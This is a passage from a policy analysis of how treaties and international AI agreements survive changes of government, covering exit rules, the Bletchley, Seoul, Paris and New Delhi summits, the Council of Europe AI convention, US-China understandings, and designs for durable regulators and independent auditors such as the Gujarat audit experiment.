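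A change of party explains the recent US moves in and out of UNESCO but not the first return. Clinton, a Democrat, spent eight years in office without rejoining, and George W. Bush, a Republican, reversed Reagan's decision to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute that return to reforms at UNESCO and to Bush's wish for international support over Iraq. The first absence lasted about nineteen years, so the finding that half of the countries that leave later return does little to show whether they return soon enough to matter.

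In 2011, under Obama, the United States remained a member of UNESCO but stopped paying its dues, because American law forbids funding UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. A record of entries and exits would show no change that year, although UNESCO had lost its largest contributor.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. No earlier American withdrawal had been this large, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of the 66, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country belongs. Most of the rest are forums, funds and programmes, and a few do not have states as members, including the UN University, which published their paper. Trump did not withdraw the country from the UN itself or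 the World Bank, where it has a veto or the largest share of votes.

The order was more severe than a count of organisations suggests. Its list also included the 1992 UN climate convention, which underlies the Paris climate agreement, and a treaty that important can matter more than dozens of study groups.

### What leaving costs

Governments would be slower to leave an agreement if doing so damaged their country's other relationships badly enough. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured part of that damage using UN records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. Schmidt looked at the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, and counted how many other treaties the remaining members later ratified that the leaver had already joined.

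A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because ratifications might have been falling anyway. Schmidt therefore compared the treaty's members with similar countries outside it, a method called difference-in-differences. In a small invented example from the paper, members ratify an average of 1.5 such treaties before the withdrawal and 0.5 after it, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5:

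(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

The withdrawal gets the blame only for the extra half a treaty per member, since the non-members' ratifications fell as well.

In the real data, withdrawing from a treaty reduced the other members' later ratifications with the departing country by an average of 7.9% over seven years. A typical treaty has about 25 members, which together would have made 368 such ratifications in that time without the withdrawal, so the loss is about 29, or roughly one per member. Countries outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal harms a country's relations with the treaty's other members more than its general reputation.

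Leaving an economic or security agreement also reduced cooperation on other subjects, whereas leaving a human rights or environmental agreement affected cooperation only in its own field. In a later study, Schmidt finds that withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty the country left but slows reform of other treaties.

A loss of 8% is probably too small to stop a leader who has promised voters to leave. Much of it would also come after the next election, when a different government might be in power. The actual loss may be larger, since the UN records omit countries that stopped complying without formally withdrawing and include exits from treaties that hardly anyone cared about. Even so, an assessor shouldn't rely on the fear of lost cooperation to keep a hostile government in an agreement.

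### Notice periods and the power to withdraw

Leaving an agreement is usually legal. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that countries choose a treaty's exit rules when they negotiate it, and that any country that ratifies the treaty accepts those rules. A country that ignores them remains a party and may be in breach. If the treaty has no exit rules, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

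North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, and the UN's Human Rights Committee held that no country could leave it. North Korea remained formally bound, but this evidently did little to protect its people's rights. A treaty that doesn't allow withdrawal may also deter governments that would have joined one they could leave.

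Most international organisations require members to give six months to a year of notice before withdrawing. The delay gives the other members time to negotiate, and the departing government can change its mind or lose an election in the meantime. Trump started the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect.

Domestic law determines who can give notice of withdrawal. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to this practice without deciding whether it was constitutional. A president may therefore be able to withdraw alone from a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate had to approve. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new statute, but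 no court has tested that law. In 2020 the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, without the 120 days' warning that Congress had required.

Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament to start leaving the EU, and a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. Britain's Parliament passed the act within two months, while South Africa cancelled its withdrawal. As with the EU's AI Act, requiring a vote protects an agreement only if legislators want to keep it.

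### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress. President Obama brought the United States in by executive agreement, without a Senate vote, and each change of party in the White House since then has reversed the American position.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The agreement enters into force with the United States as a member | 4 November 2016 |
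| Trump announces withdrawal | 1 June 2017 |
| First date on which any member can give notice | 4 November 2019 |
| First withdrawal takes effect | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden's return takes effect | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump orders a second withdrawal | 20 January 2025 |
| Second withdrawal takes effect | 27 January 2026 |

The exit clause explains the difference in speed. Members could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another year, so the first withdrawal took effect 41 months after it was announced, the day after the 2020 election. The three-year bar had expired long before 2025, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

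The United States was legally a party to the Paris Agreement for all but 107 days between November 2016 and January 2026. For about half of that period, however, the president had either announced that the country was leaving or had already withdrawn it. Trump said in June 2017 that he would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, even though its exit clause prevented him from lawfully leaving for more than three years.

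Voters had divided along the same lines as their leaders. According to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 67% of Republicans supported the first withdrawal and 80% of Democrats opposed it. Similarly, 73% of Republicans supported leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and 74% of Democrats opposed it. The older finding that changes of government in democracies hardly affect alliances may not apply to agreements on which the parties disagree this much.

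Other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States first withdrew. The chair of a group of the least developed countries called the withdrawal a "betrayal", as Schmidt recounts, and other members publicly reaffirmed their commitment. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, expects the agreement to survive the second American withdrawal too, because such announcements mainly influence the leader's own supporters.

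Rejoining the Paris Agreement may be harder for the United States next time. Only members of the 1992 climate convention can belong to the agreement, and President Biden could rejoin with a letter because the country was still in the convention. If the United States completes its withdrawal from the convention, a future president will have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved it in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count or the president would need another two-thirds vote.

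### What to look up for any agreement

Readers can answer most of the legal questions from the text of an agreement, the official list of its members and each country's own law. The other entries in the table take more research but are usually more informative about the next few years.

| What to look up | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Whether the country has ratified, and whether the agreement is in force | Before then, a new government can drop it by doing nothing |
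| The scheduled end or renewal date | The agreement may lapse without anyone deciding to leave |
| The earliest date for giving notice, and the length of notice | Together they set the earliest lawful exit |
| Who can give notice, and who must approve a return | An exit by one person may need 67 senators to undo |
| Domestic laws that carry out the agreement | They stay in force after an exit until someone repeals them |
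| The opposition's promises, and who its supporters are | These are better guides than its place on the left or right |
| Demands from dissatisfied members, and what others have offered | Concessions can weaken the agreement before anyone leaves |
| The latest payments, reports and inspections | A member may already have stopped doing its part |

It is worth working out the earliest exit date before estimating the probability of withdrawal. Suppose an agreement requires twelve months' notice and the current US president intends to stay in it. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so a new administration could not lawfully leave before 20 January 2030. With six months' notice, the date would be 20 July 2029. A company with a December 2029 deadline could therefore treat American membership as fairly safe with twelve months' notice, but not with six. In either case the new president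 could stop American payments and reports on the first day, so the company would also need to know which of its benefits depend on American money or cooperation.

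## How international AI agreements have fared since 2023

Most international agreements on AI are political declarations, which a government can abandon without giving notice. The most useful way to test whether they have lasted is therefore to look at what officials still do because of them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. Within fifteen months, the host country and the leading AI country had both changed governments. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and President Trump returned to office in the United States in January 2025.

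The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, is the clearest lasting result of the Bletchley summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, credits the summit with establishing the expert panel that writes the report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that added innovation and inclusion to the aim of safety. Sixteen AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised that before the following summit it would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

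The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, were the most specific promises to come out of any of the summits, but no government enforces them. Several companies published the safety frameworks they had promised, while others missed the deadline. Anthropic still publishes a safety policy, but its decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models.

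### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force, though some websites wrongly describe it as such. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and only one ratification, by the EU that May.

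The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once the treaty has the ratifications it needs, it takes more than three months to enter into force. If all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

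A slow start is not unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold, opened for signature in November 2001 but did not enter into force until July 2004. Around 80 countries have since joined it.

The United States signed the AI convention under President Biden, four months before Trump took office. The signature still stands, but the Trump administration has not ratified the treaty. Britain's Labour government signed on the same day and has not ratified it either, despite being in power ever since, so a change of government cannot explain every missing ratification. Interest in the treaty has continued, though, with 11 of the 21 signatures coming after the opening day.

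Even once it is in force, the convention will not cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, so a dangerous model might fall outside the treaty until the company developing it released it.

Each country also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice at any time. A new government could therefore weaken its country's obligations considerably without leaving the convention. A government that took office on 20 January and gave notice of withdrawal that day would be out by 1 May.

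The EU has chosen to apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. The European Parliament consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101 (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). A month after the EU ratified, its legislators postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The convention sets no deadlines for such duties, so it left the EU free to delay them and adds less protection against dilution than its binding form suggests.

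### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the next summit, the "AI Action Summit", in February 2025. Investment dominated it, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private money for French AI. According to RUSI, the organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room, and other groups hastily booked hotels around Paris for presentations on company safety frameworks.

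About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris AI summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The Trump administration was three weeks old, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Times had reported that the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Many people also attributed the refusals to the statement's language about diversity.

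Britain gave almost the opposite reason, saying the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions of national security.

A year later, both countries endorsed the declaration from India's summit. The text on an Indian government website (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 89 countries and organisations and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note" of guidelines, networks and shared resources. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement and contains little on security, so Britain's stated objection in Paris was probably not its only reason for not signing there.

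Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that AI companies made two new promises in New Delhi, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which the Seoul commitments were meant to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers urgently in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

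### The safety institutes and the UN panel

The governments that met in Seoul also agreed to link the public bodies that test advanced models. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network is not based on a treaty. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, sometimes in different languages, and compare their methods.

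In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed the British and American institutes in dropping "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the new US administration had narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend). Work on bias and other social harms lost support, but technical cooperation continued.

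In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and write a yearly report, but they don't tell governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against them. One hostile government could not block the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. However, the panel has no power over the countries or companies it studies.

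### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments recorded the agreement only in their accounts of the leaders' meeting, although Werbach describes it as signed. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, so the agreement required little change in US policy. Neither government has publicly renounced the agreement or has a way to check that the other is complying.

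Trump and Xi have since reached several further understandings. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after the two met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state groups. China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that China had given no date and the United States had made no similar statement.

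The plan became more definite in September, when the leaders met in Washington. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents and to hold a dedicated AI dialogue in November. They would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a commander to approve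 an operation and then let autonomous weapons choose the targets.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Anyone relying on these understandings would need to know whether the AI dialogue has met, who answers the incident channel, and whether China describes the military agreement as Bessent does. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

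### What has survived

The table covers only changes of governing party in the United States and Britain, the two countries whose positions changed most visibly. Governments also changed elsewhere, including in South Korea, where the opposition won the presidency a year after the Seoul summit.

| Agreement | Legal form | Main promise | Party changed since | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Declaration | Study risks together and keep meeting | US and UK | The expert report, and summits with other priorities |
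| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Declaration | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion | US and UK | Mainly the institutes' network |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Company pledges | Publish risk limits and withhold models that exceed them | US and UK | Published policies, at least one of them weakened |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | Make uses of AI respect human rights and democracy | US | New signatures, but only one ratification |
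| Biden–Xi nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Leaders' statement | Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | US | No known renunciation, and no way to check |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Informal network | Share research and test models jointly | US | Technical work under a new name |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declaration, without the US and UK | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Neither | Few specific duties to carry out |
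| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Report yearly and hold talks | Neither | Panel in place, with a dialogue planned for 2027 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Declaration | Support voluntary projects | Neither | Too early to judge |
| Trump–Xi understandings, 2026 | Leaders' statements | Communicate about incidents and keep humans in military decisions | Neither | Too early to judge |

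The expert report and the joint testing have lasted best through changes of government. Both are cheap and give particular people a regular task. They also place no limits on companies or armed forces, so it is hard to tell whether they survived because they had staff and a schedule or because nobody had much reason to stop them. The commitments companies made in Seoul also had a deadline, but they could be expensive to keep, and they have weakened.

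### Turnover and the other explanations

Political turnover explains the American record fairly well. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and the convention, and chaired the institutes' network. Within a month of taking office, the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris. But it endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so the content of an agreement must matter too.

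This explanation fits Britain less well. A Conservative government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Labour had replaced it by the time of the Paris summit. But in its seven months in office, Labour had already signed the Council of Europe's convention. It had also promised to regulate AI, so its election should have made Britain keener on such agreements.

The biggest political change between Britain's signature in September and its refusal in February was in Washington. Britain took the same position as the United States at both summits, refusing to sign in Paris and endorsing the declaration in New Delhi. British officials denied in Paris that they were following the American lead, and two summits are too few to prove that they were. Still, anyone judging a British commitment should probably consider the chance of a change of government in the United States as well as in Britain.

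Commercial interest can explain similar shifts in countries that had no change of leadership. Macron was president both when France signed the Bletchley Declaration and when it turned the Paris summit towards investment. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both countries did so in November 2023, the same month they signed the Bletchley Declaration.

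The sums involved have grown since then. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest data-centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU allocated about €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. A government that hopes to attract some of that investment has a reason to avoid strict promises, whichever party is in power. But commercial interest is a weaker explanation for sudden changes, such as the American one in early 2025.

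Rivalry between the United States and China mainly explains what the agreements leave out. None of the agreements in the table allows one country to inspect another's AI systems. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its own industry by treaty. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week that Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen.

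Rivals can also have reasons to cooperate. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes China's fear that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. That gives China a reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. The two countries agreed on an incident channel, which they probably would not have done if rivalry were the only factor.

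Some promises survive because they are vague, and a government cannot easily violate a declaration in which it only took note of voluntary projects. This probably explains much of the difference between New Delhi's 89 endorsers and the convention's single ratification. The two numbers are not fully comparable, however, because ratification is slower than endorsement and only certain countries can join the convention at this stage.

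The explanations are compatible because each accounts for a different part of the record. The texts probably survive mainly because they are vague, and commercial interest is probably the main reason governments with different politics have moved in the same direction. Changes of government explain when the American position changed, and perhaps indirectly when the British one did. Someone who considered only whether the signatory government was still in office would have misjudged both Britain in Paris and the United States in New Delhi.

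Three years of evidence is too little to show that these agreements will last. The ten agreements in the table have existed for about 18 years combined, and no party has formally ended any of them. But if each had a 15% chance of ending in any given year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no endings in that time (0.85¹⁸). The record therefore cannot firmly rule out a yearly chance as high as 15%, and at that rate only about 20% of such agreements would last ten years (0.85¹⁰).

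Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agreements are not independent cases, since the 2024 US election affected most of the early ones at once. The figures also count an ignored declaration as having survived. The newest agreements have not yet faced a change of government in either the United States or China, so their survival so far is not evidence of whether they would survive one.

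### Whether durable rules need a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can break the deadlock. They argue that fast progress towards global AI governance may become possible only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore. A crisis could have this effect, for example if AI failures froze financial markets or developers lost control of a system. Leaders would then have less time to object and would see cooperation as less of a sacrifice.

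The paper draws on earlier disasters. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. They could negotiate it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks. All the major economies were suffering at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and authority to respond.

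Two other cases in the paper show that harm alone is not enough to produce coordinated international action. In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little international governance because no global body had the authority to act or a plan prepared. COVID-19 has an official death toll of more than seven million, yet governments responded to it in very different ways.

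Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for a crisis by drafting treaties in advance, giving safety institutes formal emergency roles and setting up contacts between experts. They do not recommend waiting for a crisis, and they warn that waiting without preparing may lead to badly designed rules.

There are also good reasons not to rely on a crisis. The most serious AI disasters might leave nobody able to learn from them. A smaller one might not produce agreement, because its cause could be unclear. If a Chinese AI system damaged American power stations, for example, the United States might suspect an attack and retaliate before the incident channel established the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues' own analysis suggests that cooperation is easiest when every major power suffers in a similar way, and an AI accident might not affect them all equally.

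The historical evidence is also selective. People remember Chernobyl partly because reform followed it, and three detailed case studies cannot show how often crises lead to lasting rules. Some agreements came before any disaster. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed one there, and it is still in force. It probably helped that neither side badly wanted such weapons, and governments may not badly want to let AI launch a nuclear strike either.

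The US–China understandings of 2026 are a small test of the theory, because they came after the paper and without a catastrophe. They suggest that governments can agree on the least controversial preparations now. They don't refute the theory, since Wilkinson and colleagues allowed for limited cooperation on narrow subjects, and nobody yet knows whether the incident channel works.

Work on the Council of Europe's AI convention began in 2019, and it opened for signature five years later. If a disaster prompted governments to negotiate a treaty from scratch, political attention would probably fade long before they finished. Governments could issue emergency orders faster, but a later leader could cancel them just as quickly.

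## Designing commitments and regulators that last

A safeguard that works against one threat may do nothing about another. For example, barring ministers from dismissing a regulator's head helps protect the agency when the government changes, but doesn't protect it from bribery. The table lists the main safeguards with the threats they address and the biggest drawback of each.

| Safeguard | Threat it answers | Chief cost |
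|---|---|---|
| A levy on developers at a rate set by statute | Defunding by a new government | Legislators find it harder to rein in a bad agency |
| Technical staff inside the agency | Capture through reliance on companies' expertise | Salaries far above normal government pay |
| Cooling-off periods | Corruption and capture through promised jobs | Fewer experts apply |
| Published meetings | Corruption and capture | Companies share less in confidence |
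| A formal role for public-interest groups | Capture | Slower decisions and a risk of leaks |
| Auditors whom companies neither choose nor pay | Corruption and capture of the auditors | A public body has to assign, pay and check them |
| Statutes and insulated agencies | Turnover | Mistakes are harder to correct |
| Groups that gain from the policy | Turnover | They may defend it after it has stopped being useful |
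| Overlapping state and foreign rules | Turnover in any one place | Companies comply several times over |

### Money, staff and outside scrutiny

An agency that depends on a yearly budget vote can lose its funding even if the law it enforces stays the same. A levy on AI developers' revenue avoids the vote. At a rate of 0.1%, developers with combined sales of $100 billion would pay $100 million a year. A fee for each approval is a worse choice, because an agency that needs the fees has a reason to keep applicants happy.

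Independent funding can keep a regulator out of annual budget fights, but a hostile director or a determined legislative majority can still cut its money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without a yearly vote. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, asked for no new money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

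An agency without its own testers has to accept a developer's account of what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a duty to pass an assessment before release would be effective only if the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Fifty testers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, and politicians would have to defend paying them more than cabinet secretaries earn.

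Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from working or lobbying for the companies they regulated. This makes a promised job less useful as a bribe. But experts may not join the agency if they expect to be shut out of their field for two years after leaving. A rule covering only companies whose cases the official handled would normally be milder, but there are about five frontier AI developers, and a tester could easily have worked on all of them within a year. Paying former officials during the cooling-off period would reduce the problem.

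The hope of an industry job doesn't always make officials lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, had generally been tougher enforcers if they later joined law firms that defend companies. This may be because being tough showed employers their skill. Among lawyers based in Washington, however, there were signs of the opposite. A short, paid gap before senior decision-makers can join industry therefore seems easier to justify than a long ban on everyone.

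Meeting logs are more useful if they record what people asked for. The US Federal Communications Commission requires outsiders who lobby its staff on many pending rules to file a summary of what they said, usually within two business days. A similar requirement for AI rules would let researchers compare a company's requests with later changes to the text of a rule. Accusations of capture usually lack this evidence. Companies might be less willing to describe security flaws if the summaries were public, so the agency would need to keep some details confidential.

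In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite went further, proposing to give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with companies, and the same power to sue or prosecute. If officials quietly agreed to ignore a failed safety test, the group would know and could go to court. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies might capture the group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

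AI policy has plausible candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to Senate leaders whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. But full access would be dangerous when the information includes how a model helped someone design a pathogen, so the groups would need staff with security clearances. They should also have to disclose any money from AI companies and investors, some of whom already fund campaigns on both sides of the debate.

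### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, run with the state's environmental regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. Auditors had to hold technical degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

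The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
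- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the audits were largely made up. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings put 59% above it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a result shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

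Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 28.8% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5.4%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest firms.

Pollution fell as well. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

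The new system did not lead more plants to submit audits. About 30% in each group submitted none in the first year, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either year. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. The money came from funds raised for the study, so it is unknown whether the system would have survived once plants or taxpayers had to pay for it.

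### Auditors for AI companies

AI developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors in Gujarat gained from a reputation for leniency because it helped them win future work. That incentive could remain under the draft's rule, so the experiment strengthens the case against it.

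A better system would copy the main parts of the experiment. A public body would assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from a levy, and government testers would repeat some of the work. Repeating 20% of audits can deter cheating even though most false reports are never rechecked. An auditor who falsified five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). But frontier developers may release only ten or twenty important models a year, so the government could repeat the most important tests on all of them.

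Three differences call for caution:

- **Measurement:** Particles in a chimney have a concentration that two competent people will measure similarly. A model's dangerous abilities may appear only if the tester is skilled enough to bring them out. Paying auditors to match a repeat check could penalise the one who found a danger the checker missed, so an AI scheme should reward confirmed discoveries as well as agreement.
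- **Choice of auditor:** Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Random assignment achieves less if only three organisations can test a frontier model and all of them also do consulting for its developer.
- **Staging:** Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A developer could similarly submit a more restricted model than the one its own staff use. Auditors therefore need the right to choose when they test, and a way to confirm which model they are testing.

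Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, but they also cite evidence of the basic problem in credit rating. Strobl and Xia compared two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Private regulators competing for business

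Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private firms a larger role than auditing. They propose that governments set target outcomes, such as a low rate of accidents from self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could refuse a licence to any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

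They argue that legislators are too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies make value judgements that voters never approved. Competing regulators would have a reason to invent better tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. These regulators could also work in several countries, with a licence from each. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

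In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) prefers a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a private body's higher standard of care would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Government would authorise several such bodies so that different approaches could compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, makes a similar case in a statement on Capitol Releases. He calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government can hold responsible for real-world results.

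Real-world results are a poor test when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one regulator's clients have, between them, a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a better regulator's clients have a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the first group would have a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰) and the second a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰). The government would most likely see two perfect records and could not tell which regulator was better. The proposal is much more convincing for fraud and hiring discrimination, which happen often enough to measure.

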